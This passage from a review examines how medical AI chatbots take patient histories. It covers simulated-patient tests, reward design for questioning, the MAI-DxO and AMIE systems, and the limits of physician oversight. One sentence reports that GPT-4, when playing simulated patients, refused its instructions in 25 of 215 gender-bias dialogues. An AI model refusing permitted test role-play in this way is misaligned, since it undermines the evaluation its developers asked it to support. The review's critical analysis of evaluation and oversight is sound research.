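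Zuo and colleagues used this control to study patients who arrive with a wrong diagnosis in mind. For each case, GPT-4o-mini picked the most misleading wrong option, and the simulated patient argued for it throughout the consultation. The case still included the facts against it, but the patient played them down. Accuracy dropped by between 7 and 39 percentage points. GPT-4o fell from 82.3% to 73.8%, and GPT-3.5 from 64.0% to 25.0%, the rate expected from guessing among four options. Three repeat runs gave almost identical results, with standard deviations below one point.

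Between 47% and 81% of the models' errors matched the patient's theory. Zuo and colleagues compare this with the one-third expected by chance, but that baseline is too low. They used the most plausible wrong answer as the patient's theory, and a mistaken model would probably favour that answer anyway. The fall in accuracy is better evidence that the patient's opinion influenced the models.

The biased patient mostly impaired the diagnosis step. When another model, o1-mini, diagnosed from GPT-3.5's transcripts with this patient, accuracy rose from 25.0% to 63.7%, so the transcripts still contained useful facts. There was no such gain with GPT-4o's transcripts. A real patient who is convinced of a diagnosis might leave out facts that don't fit, which would make questioning matter more. But few real patients argue as persistently as the simulated one, and the researchers acknowledge that its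 persistence could exaggerate the effect. The tested models are also old.

A simulated patient can test the effect of a bias only if the model playing the patient acts it out. In AgentClinic, patients with cognitive biases lowered GPT-4's accuracy only from 52% to 48%. But GPT-4 also played the patients, and in 25 of 215 dialogues about gender bias it openly refused to follow the instructions. A small effect may therefore mean either that the doctor model is robust or that the patient was barely biased.

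Safety is the other big advantage of simulated patients. A developer can present a simulated haemorrhage hundreds of times, find the questions the model skips, correct the model and repeat the test. *SIM-UT* (2026) used this approach on triage chatbots in Kenya, South Africa and India. The team based its simulated users on real conversations, and local staff checked them. The developers dealt with unsafe behaviour by adding explicit rules and changing how the software routed conversations. The paper recommends testing these fixes again whenever the underlying model changes, which would be impractical with human volunteers.

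Medical schools also use simulated patients, to teach students history-taking. Li and Lebai Lutfi, in *Large Language Model–Based Virtual Patient Systems for History-Taking in Medical Education*, reviewed 39 studies of these systems and found generally good results. Rates of invented or irrelevant content ranged from 0.31% to 5%, and users found the systems easy to use. However, the studies typically involved 10 to 50 students and 3 to 10 experts, measured different things and had a moderate risk of bias. Few simulated a patient with several diseases. Students can still learn from a simulated patient that is somewhat too helpful, but in a safety test that helpfulness hides the model's failure to ask necessary questions.

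### Checks against real conversations

Researchers mostly check simulated patients by asking experts whether they seem realistic. For *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), two senior physicians judged whether each reply could plausibly have come from a real patient. This can catch strange answers, but it would probably miss oversharing. A woman with a headache could plausibly mention how it started without being asked, so each such reply would pass even if every simulated woman did the same, which would be unrealistic.

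In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians compared the final replies of two simulated patients in 41 dialogues. They preferred the vaguer patient in 46.3% of cases and the original PatientSim patient in 24.4%, and found the rest comparable. This suggests that doctors find vagueness realistic, but it doesn't show how vague a patient should be. *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety test for mental health chatbots, adds that clinicians may be judging against the wrong standard, because they know how people talk in therapy and people are usually much more direct with a chatbot.

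The few comparisons with human conversations so far show clear differences. *PSI-Bench* (2026) measures how closely simulated patients with depression match human ones, and reports several differences. *Multi-Stage Patient Role-Playing Framework for Realistic Clinical Interactions* (2026) tests models on a dataset based on real Chinese consultations, and finds that most of the models' replies are too formal and lack personality.

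*Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between simulated patients and human actors. The study gave ten models the same clinician questions that actors playing patients had answered in 21 consultations about breathing problems. The actors averaged 12.9 words per reply. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were close, at 11.8 and 13.2 words, but Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 36.0 and Mixtral 89.7. All ten models also stayed closer to the wording or topic of the question than the actors did.

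This design is promising, but it can't yet measure oversharing. The researchers compiled each simulated patient's record from the original conversation, so it contained only facts that the actor had revealed, and none that the actor would have kept back. The actors were also playing a role, and may volunteer more or less than people who are ill.

A better check would start with a complete record that is independent of the conversation. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, this is the full written scenario that every participant worked from, and the researchers have published the data. Anyone could count how often real and simulated participants each mentioned the sudden onset in their first message. This would give an estimate of v for a fact that decides whether someone goes to hospital, although the real participants were acting too.

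### Reading a pass and a failure

A failed simulated test can show that a doctor model has a defect. If the model repeatedly sends the simulated headache patient home without asking about onset, someone should first read the transcripts to check that the patient's answers matched its record. If they did, the developer has found a real fault, even without knowing v, because at least some real patients won't mention onset unless asked.

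A pass is harder to interpret, because the simulated patient may have volunteered information that the doctor should have asked for. Schmidgall and colleagues recommend testing each doctor model with several patient models. Running every case with both a talkative patient and a terse one would also help. If a model does much better with the talkative one, its performance with real patients could be anywhere in between. If it does equally well with both, the result doesn't depend on how much the patient volunteers.

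Even two good results would not predict how well the model performs with the public. Real patients forget, misunderstand questions and describe symptoms in ways that simulator designers did not expect. *SIM-UT* calls for monitoring after release because real conversations are longer and more varied than simulated ones. A patient simulator that only answers questions also can't show whether people will follow the advice.

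## Training and designing models to ask better questions

Most medical training for language models gives the model a complete question and rewards the right answer, so the model never needs to ask anything and gets no credit for asking good questions. Zhou and colleagues found an extreme case in HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical model. It averaged only two turns per consultation and elicited 0.1% of the relevant findings, because it diagnosed patients from little more than the chief complaint.

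Some developers now train models in simulated consultations, where a model must ask questions before it answers. Others leave the model unchanged and build a system around it that tracks what information is still missing. Both approaches raise scores in simulation, but there is much less evidence from real patients.

### Which question deserves the credit

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the behaviour in its better attempts more likely. Suppose a doctor model asks the woman with the sudden headache 12 questions and correctly sends her to hospital. The question about onset decided the outcome, and one of the other 11 was a repeat. If the only reward is for the final advice, training makes all 12 more likely, including the repeat. If the model asks 11 sensible questions in another attempt but leaves out onset and sends her home, training makes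 all 11 less likely.

This is the credit-assignment problem. The onset question should eventually stand out because it appears more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, but longer consultations require more attempts to separate it from the questions that happened to accompany it.

GRPO, a popular form of reinforcement learning, has exactly this weakness when the reward comes only at the end. The model makes several attempts at the same case, and each attempt gets an "advantage":

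advantage = (reward for this attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Training encourages everything in an attempt with a positive advantage and discourages everything in an attempt with a negative one.

### Baichuan-M3's separate rewards

The Chinese company Baichuan released a medical model in January 2026. *Baichuan-M3* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes its training, which splits each consultation into four stages: questioning the patient, listing possible diagnoses, choosing laboratory tests and giving a final diagnosis. Each stage has its own reward, so the model can earn credit for taking a thorough history even if it later names the wrong disease.

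The software passes a consultation on to the next stage only if the work so far scores above a threshold, and discards the rest. This stops poor histories from spoiling the training of the diagnosis step, but the model probably also gets little practice at noticing when its history is too thin to support a diagnosis.

The main reward comes from a checklist, or rubric. Each item has a weight between −10 and 10, positive for things the model should do and negative for things it shouldn't. Another language model judges whether each item applies to the consultation:

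reward = (Σᵢ wᵢaᵢ − sum of all negative weights) ÷ Σᵢ |wᵢ|

Here wᵢ is the weight of item i, and aᵢ is 1 if the item applies and 0 if it doesn't. Subtracting the negative weights keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

A rubric for the headache case might give 10 points for asking about onset, 5 for neck pain and 2 for family history, and subtract 3 for repeating a question. A model that asks all three questions scores 1, or 0.85 if it repeats one. A model that asks only about onset scores 0.65, and one that asks about everything except onset scores 0.5.

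The weights matter less as the checklist grows. With 15 items worth 10 points each and 14 worth 5 each, a model that missed only the onset question would still score above 0.95. A rubric reward can therefore teach a model to ask about nearly everything without teaching it that this one omission is dangerous.

To deal with wasteful questions, Dou and colleagues added a penalty for each faulty step, where a step is one exchange between patient and model:

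advantage of a step = (penalty factor × reward for the consultation − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

The penalty factor is 1 for a faultless step, about 0.1 for a serious fault such as repetition and about 0.9 for a minor one such as stiff phrasing. If a step has several faults, only the worst counts. The group average leaves out the penalties.

Training corrects repetition first and style later. Suppose a consultation receives a reward of 0.8 in a group with an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Each faultless step gets an advantage of 2, while a repeated question gets −5.2. A stiffly worded question still gets 1.2, so training hardly discourages it at first. Once most attempts receive about 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.02, the same wording gets −4.

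Dou and colleagues compared this method with two simpler ones. With GRPO and a single reward for the whole consultation, the model covered more of the checklist but asked more redundant questions. Adding a repetition penalty to that reward reduced the redundancy but made the order of the questions much less logical, presumably because training also penalised the good questions in the same consultation. This method, which penalises individual steps, reduced repetition without making the order less logical. GPT-5 graded both repetition and logic.

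The step penalty only partly solves the credit-assignment problem. It identifies bad questions, but all the unpenalized questions in a consultation get the same advantage. In the headache case, the question about onset gets no more credit than a harmless question about light.

### The score of 74.9

Baichuan-M3 scored 74.9 for clinical inquiry on ScanBench, a test with 303 cases from 12 hospital departments. It beat the second-placed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, by 12.4 points, and doctors from leading Chinese hospitals, who had at least five years' experience, by more than 20. Each case has a checklist of about 29 things to ask, about half of which are critical for making the diagnosis or ruling out danger. GPT-4.1 checks how many of these 29 or so items the model covered.

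The gap was widest for safety questions, where Baichuan-M3 scored 75.8, the next best model 48.3 and the doctors 40.1. Most models were about equally good at clarifying symptoms the patient had already mentioned. So the training seems to have helped most with red flags, which models often missed in earlier tests.

However, Baichuan built both Baichuan-M3 and ScanBench. ScanBench measures much the same thing that the model's training rewarded, which is coverage of a checklist as judged by a language model. Baichuan-M3 would probably do well on such a test even if its extra questions rarely changed a diagnosis. On OpenAI's HealthBench, it led GPT-5.2 by only 1.8 points. HealthBench covers much more than questioning, so this smaller lead neither confirms nor contradicts the ScanBench result.

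The doctors' scores are also hard to interpret. A doctor who stops after learning enough to act will miss many of the checklist's 29 items and lose points for it. ScanBench scores the final diagnosis separately, and Baichuan-M3 led there too, with 74.4. But each model diagnosed from its own consultation, so Baichuan-M3's lead could come from better questions or better reasoning. Giving all the transcripts to one diagnostician would have separated the two.

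Baichuan-M3 may also have learned habits that suit only passive patients. In three-quarters of its training consultations, the simulated patient only answers questions. The rest begin partway through, with an anxious question from the patient, who then goes back to answering passively. The team had tried simulating patients who took more initiative, but those simulations were unstable and hard to reproduce.

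Training with passive patients, who give information only when asked, helps teach a model to ask questions, because it won't find out when symptoms began unless it asks. But the model gets little practice with people who ramble, change the subject or insist on their own diagnosis.

### Learning from medical notes

Real consultations are private and seldom recorded, but hospitals write notes about every patient. In Note2Chat, published in January 2026, Zhou and colleagues turned discharge notes from 4,972 patients into invented conversations. Each patient had one of ten conditions, including heart failure, pneumonia and the skin infection cellulitis.

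GPT-4o extracted the findings from each note's account of the current illness, leaving out laboratory results and treatment. It then wrote a conversation guided by a decision tree that linked findings to possible diagnoses. A further check added missing questions and corrected places where the doctor assumed a symptom the patient hadn't mentioned.

The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to imitate these conversations. But almost every question in them gets a useful answer, which is unrealistic. They therefore had the model interview simulated patients itself, and added its most thorough successful consultations to the training data. In the last stage, the model produced 15 consultations for each patient and learned to prefer those with high rewards to those with low ones:

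reward = recall + (recall ÷ best recall) × (1 − rank ÷ 5) − length penalty

Recall is the share of the note's findings that the model elicited, best recall is the highest that any consultation achieved, and rank is the position of the true diagnosis in the model's list. If the diagnosis is not in the top five, the reward is zero. Because the reward is multiplied by recall, a lucky guess gets almost no reward. For example, if the best recall is 0.8 and the model ranks the right diagnosis first, its reward before the length penalty is 1.2 if it elicited 60% of the findings and 0.16 if it elicited 8%.

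Even with a length penalty, this reward encouraged the model to ask about everything. Average length rose from 15.8 to 27.5 turns and recall from 39.2% to 55.4%, but the model did not get better at diagnosis.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a version that treats each turn as a separate decision. Before every question, it writes a hidden summary of the information it has and a plan for its next step. The reward for a question is 1 if it elicits a new finding and 0 otherwise. The reward for a diagnosis is recall × (1 − rank ÷ 5).

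These rewards imply a rule for when the model should stop asking questions. If the model has elicited half the findings and ranks the right diagnosis first, diagnosing now earns 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4. Another question is worth asking only if it has more than a 40% chance of eliciting a new finding.

| Model | Findings elicited | Average turns | Right diagnosis ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 15.7% | 10.3 | 38.8% |
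| GPT-4o | 33.2% | 22.9 | 49.0% |
| Note2Chat, rewarded for whole consultations | 55.4% | 27.5 | 62.0% |
| Note2Chat, rewarded turn by turn | 46.2% | 17.3 | 70.0% |

The turn-by-turn version of Note2Chat elicited fewer findings than the other version but made more correct diagnoses, in ten fewer turns. This is good evidence that rewarding individual questions can produce shorter and more useful consultations. The comparison with GPT-4o is harder to interpret because GPT-4o had no special training on the ten conditions. Some of Note2Chat's 21-point lead probably comes from better diagnosis rather than better questions.

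Worryingly, the turn-by-turn reward gives no credit for a question unless the patient's note contains the answer. A doctor should ask every patient with a severe headache how fast it began, but if a migraine patient's note doesn't mention onset, training counts that question as a wasted turn. The reward also gives every new finding the same credit, whether or not it would change the advice.

Qwen2.5-32B played the patient in both training and testing and also graded the results, so Note2Chat may have learned to get answers from Qwen in particular. Note2Chat performed similarly to a practising clinician in a 20-case comparison that the researchers describe as far from conclusive, but those patients were simulated too.

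### Choosing the most informative question

Instead of counting new findings, a system can estimate which answer would most reduce its uncertainty about the diagnosis. That average reduction is the expected information gain defined earlier. The basic algorithm has five steps:

1. List the possible conditions and give each a probability.
2. Write several candidate questions.
3. Estimate how likely each answer would be under each condition.
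4. Calculate the expected information gain of each question.
5. Ask the question with the largest gain, update the probabilities with the answer, and repeat.

The agent in *MedClarify* selects questions by expected information gain. This requires no extra training, because a language model can supply the conditions, questions and probabilities. But the calculation is only as accurate as the model's estimates, and it can't detect when a condition is missing from the model's list.

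Suppose the system assigns equal probability to migraine and tension headache for the woman with the headache, and considers no other diagnosis. With the invented figures used earlier, asking whether light hurts has an expected gain of 0.28 bits. Asking about onset has a gain of zero, because a sudden start is equally rare in both conditions. The system will never ask about onset unless haemorrhage is on its list of possible diagnoses. A developer could prevent this by keeping dangerous conditions on the list for each complaint, however unlikely they seem, and by penalising the system more heavily for missing them.

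### Microsoft's simulated panel

Microsoft's MAI-DxO uses a similar idea, but it relies on written instructions and a debate instead of this calculation. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how one language model plays five doctors. One lists the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding. Another picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them. A third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests that add little, and the last checks the panel's work for errors. After debating, the panel asks questions, orders tests or gives a diagnosis. One version also tracks spending against a budget and can cancel a test after seeing its price.

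The researchers tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each starts with a few sentences about the patient, and another model, the "gatekeeper", reveals further facts only when asked. In the table, all the AI systems use OpenAI's o3 model.

| Diagnostician | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 general physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
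| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

A single panel made o3 much cheaper but hardly more accurate. Without a budget, the panel raised accuracy by 3.3 points, a gain that was not statistically significant. Across models from several companies, accuracy rose by an average of 11 points, and weaker models gained the most. The panel may therefore add less accuracy as the underlying models improve.

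In one case, a well-chosen question replaced several expensive tests. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Working alone, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and made the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO considered poisons available in the hospital and asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests. It made the right diagnosis for $795.

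The answer came from the gatekeeper, which had the whole case file and reported the facts in clinical language, though Nori and colleagues describe it as the patient's confession. A real patient might have denied drinking it, forgotten about it or misunderstood the question. The test therefore shows that MAI-DxO can produce a good question, but not that it can get an honest answer from a frightened or confused person.

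The cost limit does little to discourage excessive questioning. The panel pays a flat $300 per visit and can ask any number of questions before it next orders tests. This pricing is a reasonable way to discourage needless scans, but a patient asked 40 questions would still have to answer them all. None of the patients were healthy or had a harmless condition, so the researchers could not measure how often the system would cause a false alarm.

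The journal version appeared in *Science* in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also reports 80% accuracy on a separate set of emergency department cases. In the preprint, physicians worked without reference material, and MAI-DxO was about four times as accurate as they were. In the new study, physicians could use textbooks and the internet, and the system was still more than twice as accurate, according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). The smaller lead suggests that the original comparison was unfair to the physicians.

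Both sets of cases were simulations, as International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) points out. Microsoft next plans to test whether the tool can triage patients in emergency department waiting rooms in Boston. That test will be much closer to finding one brain bleed among many ordinary headaches.

### AMIE's staged interview

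Google's AMIE has no special medical training in the version that Brodeur and colleagues tested in a Boston clinic. It runs on an ordinary Gemini model, with different instructions for each of five phases:

- **Intake:** it greets the patient and asks for the chief complaint.
- **History-taking:** it asks questions based on its possible diagnoses and on what it still needs to know.
- **Checking the diagnosis:** it looks for facts that would separate the remaining possibilities, then summarises the history for the patient to correct.
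- **Assessment:** it presents possible diagnoses and next steps to discuss with a doctor.
- **Closing:** it answers the patient's remaining questions and can still revise its assessment.

Throughout the interview, AMIE keeps private notes containing a summary of the patient, a list of possible diagnoses, a draft plan and a list of missing facts. The list of missing facts addresses two common failures: repeating questions and losing track of unanswered ones. The separate phases delay the assessment, which should make it harder for the model to answer too soon.

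The list can include only missing facts that the model has identified. If AMIE doesn't include haemorrhage among the possible diagnoses, it may not list the headache's onset as missing, and the checking phase will then compare only migraine and tension headache. The clinic study gives some reason to worry, because AMIE's uncertainty fell by a similar amount during the conversation whether or not its final list of diagnoses was correct.

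The physicians who supervised the conversations praised AMIE's follow-up questions and its ability to steer an unfocused account back to important details. Tests with passive simulated patients can't measure that steering ability. The physicians also noticed that older patients often needed a long time, partly because they typed slowly and partly because they had long medication lists and complicated histories. Penalizing a model for long consultations could therefore lead it to cut short the histories that most need to be thorough.

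AMIE is the only one of these systems with results from real patients, but the study had no comparison group, such as similar patients using the same Gemini model with a simple instruction to take a history. The good ratings may therefore be due more to Gemini than to the five phases.

### One model to ask and another to diagnose

Some models question well but diagnose poorly, so a developer could use one model for each task, as Liu and colleagues suggested. The transcript swaps described earlier suggest that the benefit can be small. GPT-6 Luna diagnosed more accurately from GLM 5.3 Flash's consultations than from its own, but hardly more accurately than GLM did alone. Dividing the work helps most when a developer's best diagnostician is a poor questioner. If one model is good at both, adding a second increases expense with little benefit.

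Strictly separating the questioner from the diagnostician also has a drawback, because the best next question depends on which diagnoses are still possible, and a diagnostician that receives a finished transcript can't ask for a missing fact. A better design would have the diagnostician read the conversation as it develops and tell the questioner what it still needs. MediQ supports this, since it performed better when the abstention module passed its reasons to the module that writes the questions.

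Baichuan trained one specialist model for clinical inquiry and another for health advice, then trained a single model to imitate both.

Google has also separated questioning patients from advising them. Brodeur and colleagues describe an earlier version of AMIE that ended the conversation after taking the history and sent its diagnoses and plan only to a supervising doctor. In simulations, it gave that doctor better histories, diagnoses and plans than nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care physicians did. Patients don't have to interpret a list of possible diseases this way, but the doctor still has to notice if the history lacks something important.

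### Simple instructions as a comparison

The best evidence that a design changes results for people with real symptoms comes from a randomised comparison of much simpler designs by Breda and colleagues. Chatbots that asked follow-up questions or kept the conversation going were more accurate than one that let the user lead. Detailed instructions combined with reasoning before each question also helped the small model that Thawinwisan and colleagues tested with actors.

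In Breda and colleagues' study, chatbots that followed a standard list of history questions were at least as accurate as those that chose their questions freely, which also raises doubt about methods that tailor every question to the patient. With a fixed list, a developer can make sure the chatbot asks the red-flag questions for each complaint. The list may work less well for unusual diseases, because diagnosing them can require questions that no standard list would include, such as one about hand sanitizer.

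A developer who wants to justify a more elaborate system should therefore compare it with the same model following a good fixed list of questions. The developer could randomly assign patients to one or the other before a clinic visit, and the doctor could record any important facts the chat missed. If the elaborate system misses just as many, its higher scores in simulation are of little use to patients.

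## What evidence is needed before deployment

A health service choosing a doctor model will usually look at its diagnostic accuracy first, but it should also ask for separate evidence that the model asks the right questions. The argument is that a model's questions determine what information there is to interpret. Scores on complete cases don't show how well the model gathers that information, and tests with simulated patients don't show how well it would gather it from real ones. A clinician who reads the transcript afterwards is more likely to spot a wrong statement than a missing question. If all of these premises are true, every other check could miss a dangerous gap in the questioning. However, some of them are too strong as stated.

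### What other tests leave out

If a model doesn't ask about a fact, the patient may still volunteer it, medical records may list it, or a doctor who sees the patient later may ask about it. The model's questions matter for facts that can't reach the decision-maker any other way. For a public chatbot, that is almost everything the user doesn't think to mention.

When a model does the intake before a visit, the doctor can recover some of the facts it didn't ask about, but perhaps not all of them. Doctors in the Boston study of AMIE said they spent more of the visit checking facts, and a doctor who is checking facts already collected has less reason to look for missing ones.

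Complete-case scores do predict interactive ones. Across the seven models that Ravenda and colleagues tested, the correlation between the two scores is about 0.93, mainly because the weakest models did badly on both. Complete-case scores are much less useful for choosing between good models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite were less than half a point apart on complete cases, but almost 12 points apart when they had to gather the facts. Zuo and colleagues found almost no gap between the two kinds of test, but only with a simulated patient who volunteered most of the case. Even if the correlation were perfect, complete-case scores would not show which questions a model leaves out.

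Most of the evidence that simulated tests fail to predict real use comes from one simulator, used in the trial by Bean and colleagues. The developer of a better simulator would have to compare it with real patients to show that it predicts real use, so simulation can't replace the first trial with people, though it could make later trials smaller.

Testing a model's history-taking separately is not a special burden, because medical schools already test students this way in the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE). Human doctors take poor histories too, and a model that asks better questions than the available doctors could help patients even if it misses some. But that comparison is possible only if someone has measured the model's questioning.

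A model that asks the right questions as often as the average doctor may still not be as safe, because all its copies share the same habits, while doctors differ from one another. If two doctors each forget to ask about a headache's onset half the time, independently, a patient who sees both has a 25% chance of never being asked. A model might also omit the question in half of all cases, but because it always does so when the patient mentions previous migraines. A patient with that history could consult the model repeatedly and never be asked.

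### Whether a clinician would notice a missing question

Many developers propose that a clinician should check the model's work. The clinician can catch a wrong statement in a summary by comparing it with what the patient wrote, but has to think of a missing question unprompted. In the headache example, every question in the transcript is sensible and every answer is true. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, makes a similar point about facts missing from notes.

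In one study, AI reviewers were better at detecting false statements in clinical notes than missing facts. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, made 500 pairs of notes, each with one correct note and one containing a single error. Language models rated the notes' quality using the transcript of the consultation. When the error was an added or altered statement, eight versions of the judge rated the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When the error was a missing fact, they did so in 50% to 63% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

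Human reviewers may not miss omissions more often than wrong statements. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught omissions about as often as factual errors, but caught only a quarter to a third of either. This suggests that clinicians miss many omissions, which is all the argument requires. Unasked questions may be even harder to catch, because the facts missing from Fox and colleagues' notes were in the transcript, while the answer to an unasked question isn't recorded anywhere.

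Pairing a doctor with a model doesn't automatically combine their strengths. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI advice on real cases that physicians had sent to specialists. More than 80% of the potentially severe errors in the advice were omissions, such as failing to recommend a test. In a randomised part of the study, 101 generalist physicians did better with AI help than without it, but they often left out valuable AI recommendations. Including these would have made their plans better than those of either the physicians or the AI.

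Oversight also fails if the clinician doesn't see the transcript in time. Doctors in the AMIE study completed surveys for 60 visits, and in 16 of these they reported having no chance to read the transcript or summary before the appointment. The other 38 visits had no survey, so doctors could have read something before anywhere from 45% to 84% of all visits. AMIE was not connected to the clinic's records, and staff had to store each transcript securely and email it. Brodeur and colleagues expect better integration to solve this. But when a trainee saw the patient, only the trainee received the transcript, not the senior doctor who oversaw the plan.

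### Google's test of physician oversight

Google tested a stricter arrangement with actors in 2025. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025) describes guardrailed AMIE, or g-AMIE, the version that leaves all advice to a supervising doctor. A second AI agent checks each message and rewrites any that contains a diagnosis or personal medical advice. After the conversation, g-AMIE writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient. At a convenient time, the doctor reads both alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

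The study used 60 scenarios. Actors played each one three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians had to follow the same rule about advice as g-AMIE. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the cases without knowing who had taken the history, and 19 others rated the results.

The histories from g-AMIE led to better diagnoses. After review, the first-choice diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of g-AMIE's cases, compared with 53.3% for the early-career physicians and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Physicians spent about 40% less time reviewing a g-AMIE case than physicians in an earlier study spent on a full text consultation. The clinicians were doing an unfamiliar job without training, so these results probably understate what they can do. All the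 researchers worked for Alphabet.

The results on red flags are less reassuring. Each scenario listed ten red-flag questions, and g-AMIE covered 64.2% of them on average, while the two human groups covered 40.0% and 51.7%. The reviewing physicians still accepted g-AMIE's message to the patient, with or without edits, in 56 of the 60 scenarios.

This doesn't prove that the reviewers overlooked dangerous gaps. Vedadi and colleagues say a good clinician would not ask all ten questions, and the independent raters thought only four g-AMIE cases contained too little information for a decision. But the study doesn't show whether the reviewers judged the missing questions unimportant or never noticed them. Reviewers said in interviews that they wanted more ways to contact the patient. If they could easily have sent one more question, they might have accepted fewer cases as they stood.

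The reviewers were good at correcting invented or misremembered facts, but their edits did not reliably improve g-AMIE's diagnoses. After editing, the diagnoses were worse in 13 scenarios and better in at most four. One possible reason is that the reviewers and the independent raters disagreed about what a good answer was.

A health service that relies on doctors' oversight could test it more directly. It could take transcripts in which one answer changed the advice, remove that question and answer, and mix the edited transcripts with others whose summaries contain a false statement. Its own doctors would review them all as usual. If they approve the headache case without asking about onset, their review is not an adequate safeguard against that kind of omission.

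### How many consultations are enough

In the AMIE study, supervising physicians stopped none of the 100 completed conversations, 98 of which were followed by an appointment. If a problem occurs at a true rate p, the chance of seeing none in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

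| Conversations with no event | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 98 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Even if supervisors stopped none of 98 or 100 conversations, the true rate of stops could still be about 3%. The clinic had 1,452 urgent care visits during the study period, so at that rate supervisors would have had to stop more than 40 conversations if every patient had used AMIE. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 conversations with no stops, or about 4,700 with one.

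Testers must also count how often supervisors clarify symptoms to rule out an emergency. This is more useful for a safety assessment than the absence of stops, because a supervisor might not stop a conversation merely because AMIE had left out a question. There was one such clarification in 100 conversations, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4.7%.

The rate at which a model misses emergencies can only be measured in patients who have one. To show with 95% confidence that a model misses fewer than 5% of brain bleeds, a developer would have to test it on at least 59 patients with a bleed, and the model would have to catch every one. If 1% of people with an acute headache have a bleed, the developer would need to follow up about 5,900 people with acute headaches to find 59 bleeds. The AMIE conversations can add little to this evidence because the clinic had screened out emergencies.

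Actors or simulated patients can provide dangerous cases much faster, but repeating the same case adds less information than testing a new one. A rough correction is:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of runs per case and ρ is how similar the results are within a case, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If a developer runs 300 cases ten times each and ρ is 0.5, the 3,000 consultations provide about as much information as 545 independent ones. If there are no failures, the highest plausible failure rate would be about 0.55%, rather than the 0.1% it would be if all 3,000 were independent.

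### Why a trial of outcomes is not enough

A trial could measure directly whether patients come to harm. Outcomes are what matter in the end, and asking more questions is useful only if the answers help patients. But a single missing question causes serious harm so rarely that a trial of realistic size would probably not detect it. Which questions the model asks therefore matters even if patients in a trial do as well with it as with usual care.

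Suppose that 10 in 1,000 headache patients have a bleed, that eight of those 10 had a headache that started suddenly, and that patients mention this only when asked. A model sends everyone who reports a sudden start to hospital, but fails to ask about it in one consultation in ten. It therefore misses one extra bleed per 1,250 patients on average.

| Method | Headache patients needed |
|---|---|
| Read transcripts until the omission appears at least once (95% chance) | 29 |
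| Follow patients until the omission causes at least one missed bleed (95% chance) | about 3,700 |
| Compare missed bleeds with those of a model that always asks, in a randomised trial (80% chance of detecting the difference) | about 59,000 in each group |

Reading transcripts is therefore by far the cheapest way to find this fault, and a developer can do it again for every new version.

Checking transcripts works well only for questions with a known link to safety. There is good reason to ask about the onset of a severe headache, but much less reason to fail a model for not asking about family history when a patient has a sprained ankle. A trial is still needed to find problems that nobody thought to put on a checklist, including patients misunderstanding or ignoring the advice.

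### A safety case for taking histories

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Suppose a clinic wants a model to take medical histories by text, in English and Spanish, from adults who have booked an urgent appointment. A doctor will read the transcript before the visit. The main claim of the safety case is that patients will be at least as safe as they are with the clinic's current intake process.

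The stated use determines which evidence counts. The AMIE study could support part of this safety case, but because of its exclusions it provides no evidence for people whose main language is Spanish or who have only a phone. The clinic would also need a plan for conversations that move outside the intended use, as happened when two AMIE patients raised concerns that were not in their charts.

The main claim depends on several narrower ones. The numbers in this table are examples, and the clinic would have to choose its own limits.

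| Claim | Evidence | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model asks the must-ask questions for each complaint | Transcripts from terse simulated patients, then actors, then real patients | Two or more failures to ask about onset in 473 severe headache consultations |
| It doesn't stop too early | A clinician adds one question to conversations that ended in doubtful advice | The answers often change the advice |
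| It sends emergencies to hospital promptly | Actors with dangerous conditions, mixed with ordinary cases | Any miss among 59 different emergencies, or too many needless referrals |
| It works for every group the clinic serves | Separate results by language, age and confidence with medical forms | A clearly higher omission rate in one group |
| Doctors read the transcript and fill the gaps | Records of when doctors opened it, and a test with deleted questions | Unread transcripts, or gaps that doctors don't notice |

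If at most one omission occurs in 473 consultations, the clinic can be 95% confident that the true omission rate is below 1%. Before testing begins, clinicians who don't work for the developer should write a must-ask list for each complaint.

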